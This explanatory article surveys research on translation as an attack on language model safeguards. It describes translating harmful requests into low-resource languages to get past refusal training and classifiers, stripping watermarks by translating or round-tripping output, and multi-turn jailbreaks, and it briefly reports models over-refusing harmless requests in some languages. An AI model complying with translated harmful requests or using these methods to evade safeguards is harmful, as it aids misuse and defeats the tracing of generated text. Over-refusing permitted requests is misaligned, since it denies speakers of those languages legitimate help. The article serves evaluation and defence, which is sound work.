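# Translation as an attack on language model safety mechanisms

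## Safety mechanisms and what translation changes

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, add safety mechanisms to them. Some are meant to stop a model from helping with crimes or weapons, and others to make machine-written text traceable. A translation attack uses ordinary translation to get past such a mechanism, and it requires neither clever wording nor access to the model's internals. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) reports that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, engaged with 79% of harmful requests translated with Google Translate, compared with under 1% in English. GPT-4 has long been superseded, and how much of the weakness remains depends on the model and the mechanism.

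In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) distinguish malicious users who exploit this weakness from people who encounter it simply by writing in their own language and get less protection than an English speaker would.

### Four mechanisms

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. After pretraining a model on a large collection of text, a developer trains it further to give the answers that human raters or another AI model prefer. For a request to help with a burglary, the preferred answer is a refusal. After enough examples, the model also declines harmful requests that were not in the examples. The tendency to refuse lies in the same parameters that produce everything else the model writes, not in a list of forbidden sentences.

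A safety classifier is a separate model, usually smaller and cheaper to run than the main model, that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. An operator can use one to block requests before they reach the main model and another to block answers before they reach the user. The classifier produces a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the system blocks the text.

A watermark is a statistical pattern put into generated text so that software can later identify its origin. *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the field's foundational scheme. Before each new word, the software uses the preceding text as a seed to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" and a "red" list, then makes the model more likely to choose a green word. Human readers don't notice the pattern, but a program that can recompute the lists finds more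 green words than chance would produce.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as information about dangerous pathogens or a private person. A model with refusal training still has the knowledge but declines to reveal it. Removing the knowledge matters most when anyone can download the model and train the refusals away.

### Form and meaning

Each of these mechanisms acts as a function *f* that takes a text *x* and returns a verdict: refuse or answer, safe or unsafe, watermarked or not, known or unknown. Here *m(x)* is the meaning of the text, and *s(x)* is its surface form, which includes its words, word order, script and word frequencies. A request for help with a burglary is as harmful in French as in Korean, so the verdict should depend on *m(x)* and not on *s(x)*. If *T(x)* is a translation of *x*, then *m(T(x))* ≈ *m(x)*, and a mechanism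 that works as intended gives *f(T(x))* = *f(x)*.

A safety mechanism receives only the form of a text. A classifier trained on English examples may rely largely on particular English words, and its developer cannot easily tell, because in English those words and the harmful meaning occur together. Translation replaces the words but keeps the meaning, so the classifier's output changes if it depended on the words.

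Watermarks fit this account a little awkwardly. In refusal training, classifiers and unlearning, dependence on form is an accident of training that better training might repair, but a word-level watermark puts its pattern in the choice of words on purpose. A detector should track a text's origin, which translation does not change. Meaning alone cannot reveal that origin, since a person and a machine can make the same point. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) lists translation, word segmentation, morphology and script among the things that can alter the evidence available to a detector.

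A changed verdict after translation is not enough to show that a safety mechanism depends on the form of a request, because the translation may have changed the meaning. If translation has made a harmful request harmless, the model is right to answer it.

### Where the translation happens

If a user translates a request into Italian before sending it to the model, refusal training and any classifier that screens prompts have to work in Italian. Unlearning does too, since a model may answer an Italian question about a removed subject even if it doesn't answer the same question in English. Models mostly reply in the language of the request, so any classifier that screens answers also has to work in Italian.

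Translating an answer after it has left the model affects only the watermark, because refusal and screening happen earlier. The operator has no control over what a user does with the text. He and colleagues give the example of someone who generates fake news in English with a watermarked model and then translates it into Chinese. The story can mislead readers in either language, but the translation no longer contains the English words that carried the watermark's pattern.

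Round-trip translation takes a text into a pivot language and back, which changes its wording but not its final language. It can disturb the watermark in a model's English answer while keeping the answer in English. It can also be used to paraphrase an English request. Because the request is still in English, any change in a safety mechanism's verdict comes from the new wording or from damage to the meaning.

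An attacker can also run the whole exchange in another language. Yong and colleagues translated English requests, gave them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back into English. Zhiwei He and colleagues used the same procedure against watermarks. Unlike round-trip translation of an answer, this procedure translates the answer only once, because the model writes it in the other language. Translating the request can get it past refusal training, and translating the answer can remove the watermark, so one procedure can defeat both mechanisms.

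### Tokens

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments or single bytes. Many tokenizers build their set of tokens by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Common strings end up as single tokens. A language with little text in the sample gets fewer merges, as *The Token Tax* (2025) notes, so its words break into more tokens.

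The usual measure is fertility, the mean number of tokens per word. *Tokka-Bench* (2026), a comparison of tokenizers, reports a fertility of 1.3 for English and 1.7 for German with the tokenizer of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. GPT-2's tokenizer, from 2019, used an average of 7.5 tokens per Hindi word.

A tokenizer's rules, as well as scarce training data, can cause it to split words into many tokens. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes an English-Nepali tokenizer that used about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word regardless of how much Nepali text it was trained on. The cause was a rule inherited from GPT-2 that keeps only unbroken runs of letters together. Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters, classes the vowel signs in Nepali's script as marks, not letters, so the rule split words at every vowel sign, and training on more text could not rejoin the pieces.

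A safety mechanism receives a translated request as a different, often longer, string of tokens that has little in common with the English one. Training on the English string carries over to the translation only through the correspondence the model has learned between the two languages.

### High-, medium- and low-resource languages

Researchers classify languages by how much training text exists in them. Deng and colleagues use each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the training text for language models. A language is high-resource above 1%, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) still uses these thresholds.

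Studies classify languages by resource level differently, so two studies of "low-resource languages" may have no language in common. Deng and colleagues classed Bengali as low-resource in 2023, while Yoo and colleagues, using the archive's figures for November 2024, class it as medium-resource. Yong and colleagues followed a different scheme, in which Bengali is also medium-resource but Hindi is high-resource. Yoo and colleagues class Hindi as medium-resource.

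The shares also only approximate the mix of languages a given model was trained on. Common Crawl runs a language detector that covers 160 languages over its pages and counts the primary language of each page. Developers rarely disclose their own mixture. Yoo and colleagues note that Qwen3, a model from a Chinese company, was probably trained on a larger proportion of Chinese text than the Common Crawl share suggests. The tiers also don't measure how many people speak a language. Bengali, for example, has 285 million native speakers, according to Deng and colleagues.

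### How machine translation loses meaning

Translation software leaves things out, shifts meaning and sometimes invents content. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) measured this by sending 200 English texts through chains of four languages and back into English. A judge model compared each result with the original and deducted 1 point for an awkward phrase, 5 for a change of meaning and 25 for a complete loss of meaning or an invention. A score of 80 counted as a pass. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, passed on 97% of texts in the high-resource chains and 59% in the low-resource ones, where the next best model passed on 32%. These figures overstate the damage to a simple attack, which is translated only once. Informal texts fared worst, with an average pass rate of 31% across all models, compared with 62%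 for texts that tested plain logical content.

Harmful text is also difficult to translate because the translator may be a language model with refusal training. It may decline to translate a request, or soften it without notice. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) says that an adequate translation must keep the requested action, its target, its constraints and its level of detail, and add no warning. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) adds that the translation must be neither softer nor harsher than the original.

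Recent translators mostly preserve the meaning of requests. Al Sahili and colleagues tested 11 languages, and a judge model found the intended meaning intact in 99.6% of the translations it assessed. An audit in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* found harmful intent preserved in 93.6 to 100% of requests, depending on the lower-resource language. In both cases the auditor was another language model, whose own command of the language is open to doubt. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lost in Translation?* that some kinds of harm survive translation almost intact while others become distorted or disappear. *CREST* (2025), which presents a safety classifier trained on translated data, notes that translation may lose cultural cues.

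### Measuring success and failure

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. Researchers use two other measures for classifiers and watermark detectors, which return scores.

Suppose a classifier scores prompts from 0 to 10. Four harmful prompts get 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five harmless ones get 7, 4, 2, 1 and 1.

- **True positive rate at a fixed false positive rate.** If the operator accepts no false alarms, the system can block only scores above 7. It catches two of the four harmful prompts, a true positive rate of 50% at 0% false positives. If the operator accepts one false alarm among the five harmless prompts, the threshold can drop to 5, and the system catches three of four: 75% at 20% false positives.
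- **AUC.** This is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, and it involves no threshold. There are 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.85. Chance would give 0.5.
- **Attack success rate.** With the stricter threshold, the prompts that scored 6 and 3 reach the model. If the model refuses one and gives a harmful answer to the other, the attack success rate is one in four, or 25%.

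Suppose that translating all nine prompts halves every score. The order of the scores is unchanged, so the AUC is still 0.85. But the highest score is now 4.5, so a threshold of 7 catches none of the prompts. A classifier tuned on English can therefore have a respectable AUC in another language and still block nothing there.

The choice of false positive rate can change the measured detection rate just as much. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) reports that one detector caught 52.1% of watermarked texts after translation into German at 1% false positives, and 90.4% at 5%. But at 5%, a school using such a detector would wrongly flag about 50 of every 1,000 honest student essays.

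Attack success rates are hard to compare because studies differ in what they count as a harmful answer. Yong and colleagues counted any answer that engaged with the request, while Yoo and colleagues counted only clear and useful assistance, the top grade on a four-point scale. Some figures also combine languages. For the 79% reported for GPT-4, a request counted as successful if it worked in any one of four low-resource languages, so the figure is higher than the rate for any of the four alone. A fair test also measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refused every message in Bengali would have an attack success rate of zero in that language but be useless to its speakers.

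### Mismatched generalisation

The best-known explanation of why refusal can depend on the language of a request comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Pretraining covers a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a model picks up abilities that the safety examples never touch, such as following instructions in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The model can still follow an instruction written this way, but its training to refuse does not carry over. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation, and they include translation into other languages among their examples.

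They offer mismatched generalisation as a hypothesis, alongside another they call competing objectives, in which a prompt sets a model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe. Translation alone adds no such conflict, so mismatched generalisation is the natural candidate here. Its premise is plausible because, as Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, most methods and tests for safety training were made for high-resource languages, especially English.

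If the hypothesis is right, attacks should succeed most often in languages that a model handles well enough to give useful answers but has had little safety training in. They should fail where the model can barely process the request, and succeed less often as developers add safety training in that language. Making models larger would not help by itself, because a larger model can handle more languages, and each new one is open to attack unless safety training covers it too.

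Wei and colleagues extend the argument to classifiers, noting that a filter less capable than the model it guards cannot flag text it cannot read. A similar explanation may also apply to unlearning if the examples used for removal were all in English. It does not apply to word-level watermarks, because they do not use any learned recognition of harm that could fail to generalise.

The original evidence for this account was indirect, because Wei and colleagues could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the account as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood. There is at least one rival explanation, in which a model might represent a translated request as harmful, just as it does the English original, but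 fail to turn that representation into a refusal. Attack success rates cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Doing so requires examining the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes inside its layers while it processes a text.

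## Harmful requests translated into low-resource languages

In 2023, two research groups separately measured how often OpenAI's models answered harmful requests that had been translated. OpenAI has since replaced those models, so the results don't describe its current ones, but later studies still use the same test sets and counting methods.

### GPT-4 in 2023

Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, an English benchmark, into each of 12 languages. The scheme they followed classed four of the languages as low-resource, four as medium-resource and four as high-resource. They gave GPT-4 each translation with nothing added and set the model to pick the most likely token at every step, which removes most of the chance variation between runs. Human annotators then sorted the answers by whether they engaged with the request, refused it or were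 unclear.

GPT-4 engaged with five of the 520 requests (0.96%) in English, and with 53.08%, 43.08%, 28.85% and 15.96% of them in the four low-resource languages. It engaged with fewer than 15% in each of the other eight languages.

The two lower figures arose largely because GPT-4 knew those languages badly, not because it refused more often. It refused about 5% of requests in one and 18% in the other, and roughly two-thirds of its answers in each were unclear. Often it named the language or translated the request into English instead of acting on it. Sometimes it misread the request, for instance by taking a computer script for the script of a play. This fits mismatched generalisation, since refusal training had mostly stopped working in these two languages.

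An answer that engages with a harmful request may still be of little use. Yong and colleagues found that harmful answers to translated requests were less detailed than those produced by a popular English role-play prompt. The role-play prompt worked on 55.77% of requests, slightly more than the best single language. Translation had a higher success rate only when the researchers combined the results from several languages.

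### Trying several languages

That way of counting produced the figure of 79%, for the four low-resource languages combined. Suppose that failure in one language had no bearing on failure in another. The chance that a request fails in all four would then be the product of the four failure rates:

0.4692 × 0.5692 × 0.7115 × 0.8404 ≈ 0.160

If failures in different languages were independent, the combined success rate would be 84.0%, close to the 79.04% that the researchers observed. The combined rate would have been no higher than 53.08%, the best rate for a single language, if exactly the same requests had succeeded in every language. So a request that failed in one language often worked in another, although failures overlapped somewhat more than they would by chance. Assuming independence also slightly overestimates the combined rate for the other two groups.

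| Group of four languages | Average of the four single rates | Success in at least one language | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | 35.2% | 79.0% | 84.0% |
| Medium-resource | 8.3% | 21.9% | 29.5% |
| High-resource | 3.4% | 11.0% | 12.9% |

Extra attempts raise any success rate, but they don't explain the gap with English. Four attempts in English, each with a 0.96% success rate, could have succeeded on at most 4% of requests.

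The combined rate can never be lower than the highest single rate. Even if a model refused every harmful request in three of the four languages, an attacker could still use the fourth, so the weakest language limits protection against anyone who can choose between them. Fixing the other languages achieves very little. Assuming that success in each language is independent, cutting the lowest of the four rates to zero would reduce the combined rate from 84% to 81%, while cutting the highest to zero would reduce it only to 66%, because an attacker could still use the next weakest language.

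Low success rates in individual languages can also add up to a high overall rate. Google's translation service covered 77 low-resource languages at the time, and if each request had an independent 2% chance of succeeding in each language, 79% of requests would succeed in at least one. Real failures would surely overlap more than that, which would lower the total, but a developer who finds a 2% rate in every language could still underestimate the risk.

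The "any language" count does overstate an attacker's chances, because it leaves out the risk of detection. An operator who watches for repeated harmful requests from one account gets several chances to notice the attack. The count is also irrelevant to ordinary users, since someone who writes only in Zulu is affected only by the Zulu rate.

### Accidental and deliberate misuse

Deng and colleagues designed their test set, MultiJail, to cover both kinds of user. Of its 315 English requests, 15 come from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and the other 300 are the opening messages of conversations in which testers tried to get harmful content out of Anthropic's models. Native speakers translated the requests into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample. The researchers translated the models' answers into English and had GPT-4 grade them. In a pilot, its grades had agreed closely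 with those of human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The test for accidental misuse used the bare request, as an ordinary speaker might send it. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 0.95% of requests in English, 3.60% in other high-resource languages, 4.13% in medium-resource languages and 10.16% in low-resource languages. For ChatGPT, which then ran the older GPT-3.5, the rate was 0.63% in English and 14.92% in low-resource languages. With both models, speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to get a harmful answer as speakers of high-resource languages other than English.

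To test deliberate misuse, Deng and colleagues added an English jailbreak prompt, a text written to stop a model from refusing, to the harmful requests. GPT-4's rate of unsafe responses rose to 28.25% in English and averaged 40.71% across the other nine languages. Resource level now made little difference, with rates of 40% in high-resource languages, 37% in medium-resource languages and 45% in low-resource languages. The researchers suspect that the jailbreak prompt dominated the model's decision. When they translated the jailbreak prompt too, ChatGPT's average rate fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. They guess that the model no longer fully understood the jailbreak instructions.

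If a request counts as successful when it worked in any of the nine languages, the success rate against GPT-4 was 27.30% with bare requests and 79.05% with the jailbreak prompt. The second figure nearly matches the 79.04% of Yong and colleagues, but only by coincidence, since their attack did not use a jailbreak prompt.

The two studies report different results for bare requests in low-resource languages, probably mostly because they classed different languages as low-resource, rather than because their requests or grading differed. GPT-4 averaged 35% in one study's low-resource languages and 10% in the other's, but the two groups have no language in common. Both studies tested the same version of GPT-4, and in the five other languages that appear in both, it averaged 6.1% and 5.5%, with a difference of at most 5.3 points in any one language.

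A model that barely works in a language can also have a low rate of harmful answers. Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, gave harmful answers to under 3% of the non-English requests in MultiJail, but 22% of its answers to those requests were irrelevant or incoherent. In the low-resource languages, the figure was 33%.

### Single requests to newer models

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, repeated the experiment on seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Gemini 2, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-3-mini. They used Google Translate to put the MultiJail requests into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, which each make up less than 0.01% of Common Crawl.

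To make sure that attacks did not fail simply because of bad translation, the researchers translated every request back into English and compared it with the original on three standard similarity scores. They kept a request only if all three scores were more than one standard deviation above the average for that language, which left only 47 requests.

Translation alone mostly failed. DeepSeek-V3 was the only model with a success rate above 10% in any language, reaching 17.4% in one and 13.0% in another. Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant (p = 0.089). With only 47 requests, each answer changes a rate by about two percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest gap. The filter may also have favoured short, plain requests, which are the easiest to translate and perhaps the easiest to recognise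 as harmful.

The evidence of improvement since 2023 is stronger for isiZulu than for Kiswahili. Marx and Dunaiski contrast their results with a rate of 83.49% for ChatGPT in Kiswahili, taken from Deng and colleagues, but this is the wrong comparison because that rate was measured with the jailbreak prompt attached. With the bare request, ChatGPT gave harmful answers to only 7.94% of the Kiswahili requests, so on this evidence there was little weakness to repair. In isiZulu, GPT-4 engaged with 53% of requests in 2023, and none of the seven newer models exceeded 17.4%. The requests came from different test sets, but the two sets gave similar results in the five languages where they can be compared, so a fall of that size is probably real.

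### Conversations instead of single requests

The same seven models did much worse in conversations that spread a harmful aim over several messages. Marx and Dunaiski started with 537 English conversations in which human testers had already succeeded against a model, and kept the 55 that passed their translation filter. On average across the models, these conversations succeeded 73% of the time in English and between 46% and 69% of the time in the four African languages, depending on the language.

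Translation did not make the attack more effective here, and in most cases it made it less effective. The harmful answers resulted from the conversation itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant of the seven models, still gave harmful answers in 52.7% of the English conversations.

This comparison is biased because every conversation was selected for having worked in English. The software also sent the messages in a fixed order, regardless of the model's replies. Sent this way, a conversation that depends on the exact wording of its steps may work in English but fail in translation. The experiment shows that these models were vulnerable to long conversations in any language, but it is weaker evidence that their safety training was equally effective in all languages.

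In isiXhosa and isiZulu, where success rates were lowest, the models also produced more irrelevant and nonsensical text. GPT-4 had shown the same pattern in 2023 in the two low-resource languages it handled worst.

### Human and machine translation

If attacks fail because they are badly translated, better translation should make them more effective. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor and offer two pieces of evidence.

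Success in the translated conversations rose with translation quality, with correlation coefficients between 0.87 and 0.92 depending on the similarity score. The paper does not give the number of data points behind these coefficients. It reports average quality for four languages, and if the correlation runs across those four averages, it would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Data from four languages also can't separate the effect of translation quality from that of the model's own command of the language. Google Translate and a language model are likely to be good at the same languages, for the same reason.

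The other is a trial in which native speakers corrected the machine translation of the opening message, then continued the conversation themselves for up to ten messages, adapting to the model's replies. Success rates rose by 20.0 points in Afrikaans, 12.7 in isiZulu, 12.3 in isiXhosa and 1.0 in Kiswahili, which had only one tester.

But the trial cannot show that better translation helped, though it may well have. Testers who worked in English, with nothing to translate, gained 15.3 points, more than in three of the four African languages and more than the four-language average of 11.5. A person who can react to the model's replies does better than a fixed script, and this could account for the whole improvement. The testers also judged their own success and tested only three models, whereas the machine averages appear to cover all seven, including the resistant Claude 3.5 Haiku.

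The best comparison of human and machine translation for single requests is still from 2023, when Deng and colleagues replaced their human translations with machine translations. ChatGPT's average rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 10.19% to 11.15%. Machine translation was already good enough that an attacker gained no advantage from having a native speaker translate the requests.

### A larger test with higher rates

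Five months after Marx and Dunaiski, Migone (2026) published a much broader study, *Global Security Blind Spots*, with less reassuring results. Migone tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages, and measured how many of the requests that a model handled safely in English received an unsafe answer after translation. The average share, which Migone calls the bypass rate, ranged from 21.9% to 44.4% across models.

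Despite the date, these are probably not 2026 models, because Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety*, published in December 2025, appears to be an earlier account of the same study. It reports the same numbers of models and languages. Welo Data sells multilingual testing, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious. According to its account, the prompts came from AdvBench, MultiJail and three other collections, commercial software translated them, and an automated grader scored more than 210,000 answers.

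Several differences could explain why this study found so much more than the test with 47 filtered requests. It covered nearly twenty times as many low-resource languages and did not use only the best translations. It also defined harm more broadly. Welo Data lists 14 categories, including misinformation and medical advice, and some of its prompts were controversial rather than plainly criminal. Models refuse such prompts less consistently in any language.

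The bypass rate also counts changes in only one direction, from a safe answer in English to an unsafe one in translation. If a model's answers vary between attempts, some requests would count as bypasses even if the "translation" were a second attempt in English. Changes in the opposite direction are common enough to matter. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Koyejo (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

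Welo Data also reports the simple difference in unsafe answers between English and the other languages, which avoids this problem. It ranged from less than 6 points to 25. The models with the smallest difference were no safer, because they gave unsafe answers at a high rate in every language. Migone warns against ranking models by bypass rate at all. Nine of the ten models changed rank when the study calculated it in three ways from the same answers.

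Together, the two studies leave little doubt that translation still got harmful requests past some 2025 models. They don't settle whether it worked for one request in twenty or one in three, and the rate probably depends on what counts as harmful.

### Tests by governments and developers

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by nine governments and public bodies. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led it, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The testers gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, about 700 prompts in each of ten languages. Some prompts were requests for help with crimes or private information, some were attempts to override the model's instructions, and others were harmless. Native speakers graded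 the answers as acceptable or not.

Every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Mandarin Chinese and Japanese, which are not low-resource languages, also lagged behind English. Protection was weakest against jailbreaking and strongest on intellectual property. In five languages, including Kiswahili and Mandarin, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

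An acceptable answer had to be both relevant and safe, so these figures are not attack success rates. An incoherent reply could lower the score without helping anyone do harm. Vij and colleagues call the results indicative because they come from a single run per language and few annotators. The choice of model could matter more than the language. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), an analysis of evaluation projects in Africa, notes that the two models' Kiswahili results differed by up to 31 percentage points.

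Both models were already old when the report came out, and comparable numbers for the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find. Developers publish long reports on new models, called system cards, but an overall refusal rate can hide a low rate in one language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, shows that new models do not always improve on earlier ones. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although the safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website improved the result.

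Most multilingual safety tests include 10 to 20 of the world's 7,000 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body. Tests for the gravest dangers, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks, are especially concentrated in English.

The Frontier Model Forum adds that when a chatbot fails in another language, it is unclear whether the model failed to refuse, the safety classifiers around it failed to block the exchange, or both. It recommends testing the model on its own and the finished product separately, since the two failures need different fixes.

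## Separating language effects from mistranslation and grading errors

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of a set of requests in English and to 15% of the same requests in Javanese. Its refusal training may work less well in Javanese, but the translator may also have garbled some of the requests, or the grader, usually another language model, may have misread some of the answers. Comparing two studies is harder still, because a high rate can also come from a model that refuses poorly in every language or from requests that get past most models. An attack success rate combines the effects of all these causes, so it doesn't show whether the model needs more safety training or the test needs better translations.

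### The item response model

In May 2026, Koyejo and colleagues at Stanford tried to pull the causes apart with item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams. An exam board can't compare two students by their raw scores if they sat different papers, so it estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the whole table of answers. Here the models are the students, the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The probability of a safe response is

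P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. The other symbols are:

- θ, the model's general tendency to respond safely
- δ, how much safer or less safe that model is in this language than in English
- β, how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English
- γ, how much harder the language makes every prompt
- τ, how much harder this one prompt is in this language than β and γ would predict
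- α, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. The numbers in this example are invented. It uses α = 1 and θ = 1.5, and everything else is zero unless the table gives a value.

| Illustrative case | Calculation | P(safe) |
|---|---|---|
| English | σ(1.5) | 0.82 |
| A language with γ = 0.3 | σ(1.5 − 0.3) | 0.77 |
| One prompt in that language with τ = 1.0 | σ(1.5 − 0.3 − 1.0) | 0.55 |

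The language lowers this model's probability of a safe response by five percentage points, and the one awkward prompt lowers it by another 22. In the real data α averaged 2.72, which would make the three probabilities 0.98, 0.96 and 0.63. A model can look almost equally safe in two languages and still do badly on a particular prompt in one of them.

The equation has no term for translation or grading errors. Those that affect a single prompt end up in τ. If a grader is too harsh throughout a language, that error ends up in γ. To find out what τ consists of, the researchers had to compare it with separate measurements of translation quality and grader disagreement.

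The terms can also offset each other. Adding 0.3 to γ and subtracting 0.3 from every τ in that language leaves all the predictions unchanged. To prevent this, Koyejo and colleagues chose 40 prompts that had behaved most alike across languages as anchors and held their τ close to zero. The anchors do not stop γ and δ from offsetting each other in the same way. The data would be identical whether a language was hard for every model or every developer had neglected safety training in it, so the division of the effect between γ and δ depends entirely on the assumptions built into the fit.

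Another assumption is that each prompt has the same α in all ten languages. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) give some reason to doubt this in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* They fitted similar statistical models to the answers of about 100 smaller language models on translated tests of maths and general knowledge. On a scale where 1 means that the questions rank identically in every language, agreement on the maths test was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for α. If the same is true of safety prompts, part of the prompt-specific gap in the Stanford model may be a change in how well the prompt separates language models.

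### The Stanford test

Koyejo and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on the 315 harmful requests of MultiJail, in English and nine other languages. Most were small, cheap models from 2024 and 2025, not the companies' strongest. Each model ran at up to four settings of randomness, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, and GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million responses.

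The repeated runs mattered most in low-resource languages, which are the ones researchers most want results for, because a model was more likely to refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. A test with one run per prompt is therefore least reliable in these languages.

When the researchers hid a random fifth of the results, the fitted model predicted them well, ranking them with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.89 for looking up how other configurations had done on the same prompt in the same language. When they hid all the results of one company, the lookup did better, with an AUC of 0.86 against the model's 0.83. Good prediction doesn't show that the model's terms correspond to real causes, though, and the list of prompts with the largest τ is less stable than the predictions. When the researchers refitted the model using each of the other languages as the reference instead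 of English, two versions shared, on average, only about 55 of their top 100 gaps.

### English as the least safe language

English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations. They were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's model and two of the five of Anthropic's Claude. Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. In its versions that answer without step-by-step reasoning, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%.

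The count of 22 overstates how widespread the reversal is. Different settings of one model behave almost alike, so it is fairer to count models. English came last for six of the 16 models, four of them versions of Grok. Outside Grok, it came last for six of 45 configurations, or 13%. If language made no difference, each of the ten languages would come last 10% of the time. The GPT and Claude models were generally safer in English, as earlier research suggests. The reversal is therefore large and consistent in Grok, present in DeepSeek, and nearly absent in the other models tested.

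The researchers repeated the experiment on XSafety, a collection in ten widely spoken languages from *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023). English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok configurations among the 22. The replication used a single run per prompt. It confirms that English can be a model's worst language and that this is not peculiar to Grok, but it doesn't confirm which models have the problem.

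XSafety helps answer the objection that prompts written in English may work best in English. Most of its English prompts are themselves translations, because Wang and colleagues took 13 of its 14 categories from a Chinese dataset, although Koyejo and colleagues describe both collections as English-authored. The prompts are also not inherently more dangerous in English, since all four models that Wang and colleagues tested on the same collection in 2023 were safest in English.

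Other tests show occasional reversals, most of them small. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers to 12 of 200 English requests (6.0%) and three of the Bengali versions (1.5%). On a second set of 520 requests, it gave unsafe answers more often in Bengali. The open-weight models in the same study were much safer in English than in low-resource languages. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which adds Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese to English, two DeepSeek models were slightly less safe in English than across all four languages, while the newer Grok 4.3 showed no difference. None of the added languages is low-resource, so this result is weak evidence on whether xAI has removed the pattern that the Stanford group found. In the joint government test, Vij and colleagues were surprised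 to find that private information was less well protected in English than in other languages, by up to 14 percentage points compared with the best-performing language.

Nobody has yet explained the reversal. Some of it could be indiscriminate caution, which a test made up only of harmful requests can't detect. Al Sahili and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on harmless requests. Its harmfulness score fell from 6.5 out of 100 in English to 1.4 in Bengali, but it also refused 23.7% of harmless requests in Bengali, compared with 6.4% in English. In contrast, Llama 3.1 8B's harmfulness score rose from 1.5 in English to 8.0 in Turkish. It is not yet known whether Grok's lower rates outside English also come with more refusals of harmless requests.

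### Incomprehension mistaken for safety

A model that doesn't understand a request won't give a harmful answer to it. If responses are graded only as safe or unsafe, this failure is counted as safe, as if the model had refused. This happened with GPT-4 in two low-resource languages in 2023, and it still happens with newer systems. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models that read both text and images, found low attack success rates in several low-resource languages. Refusal rates were also very low, so the models were mostly failing to understand the requests, which the paper calls "robustness-by-failure". *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) suggests that the same problem may explain a low attack success rate in Norwegian, which is not a low-resource language.

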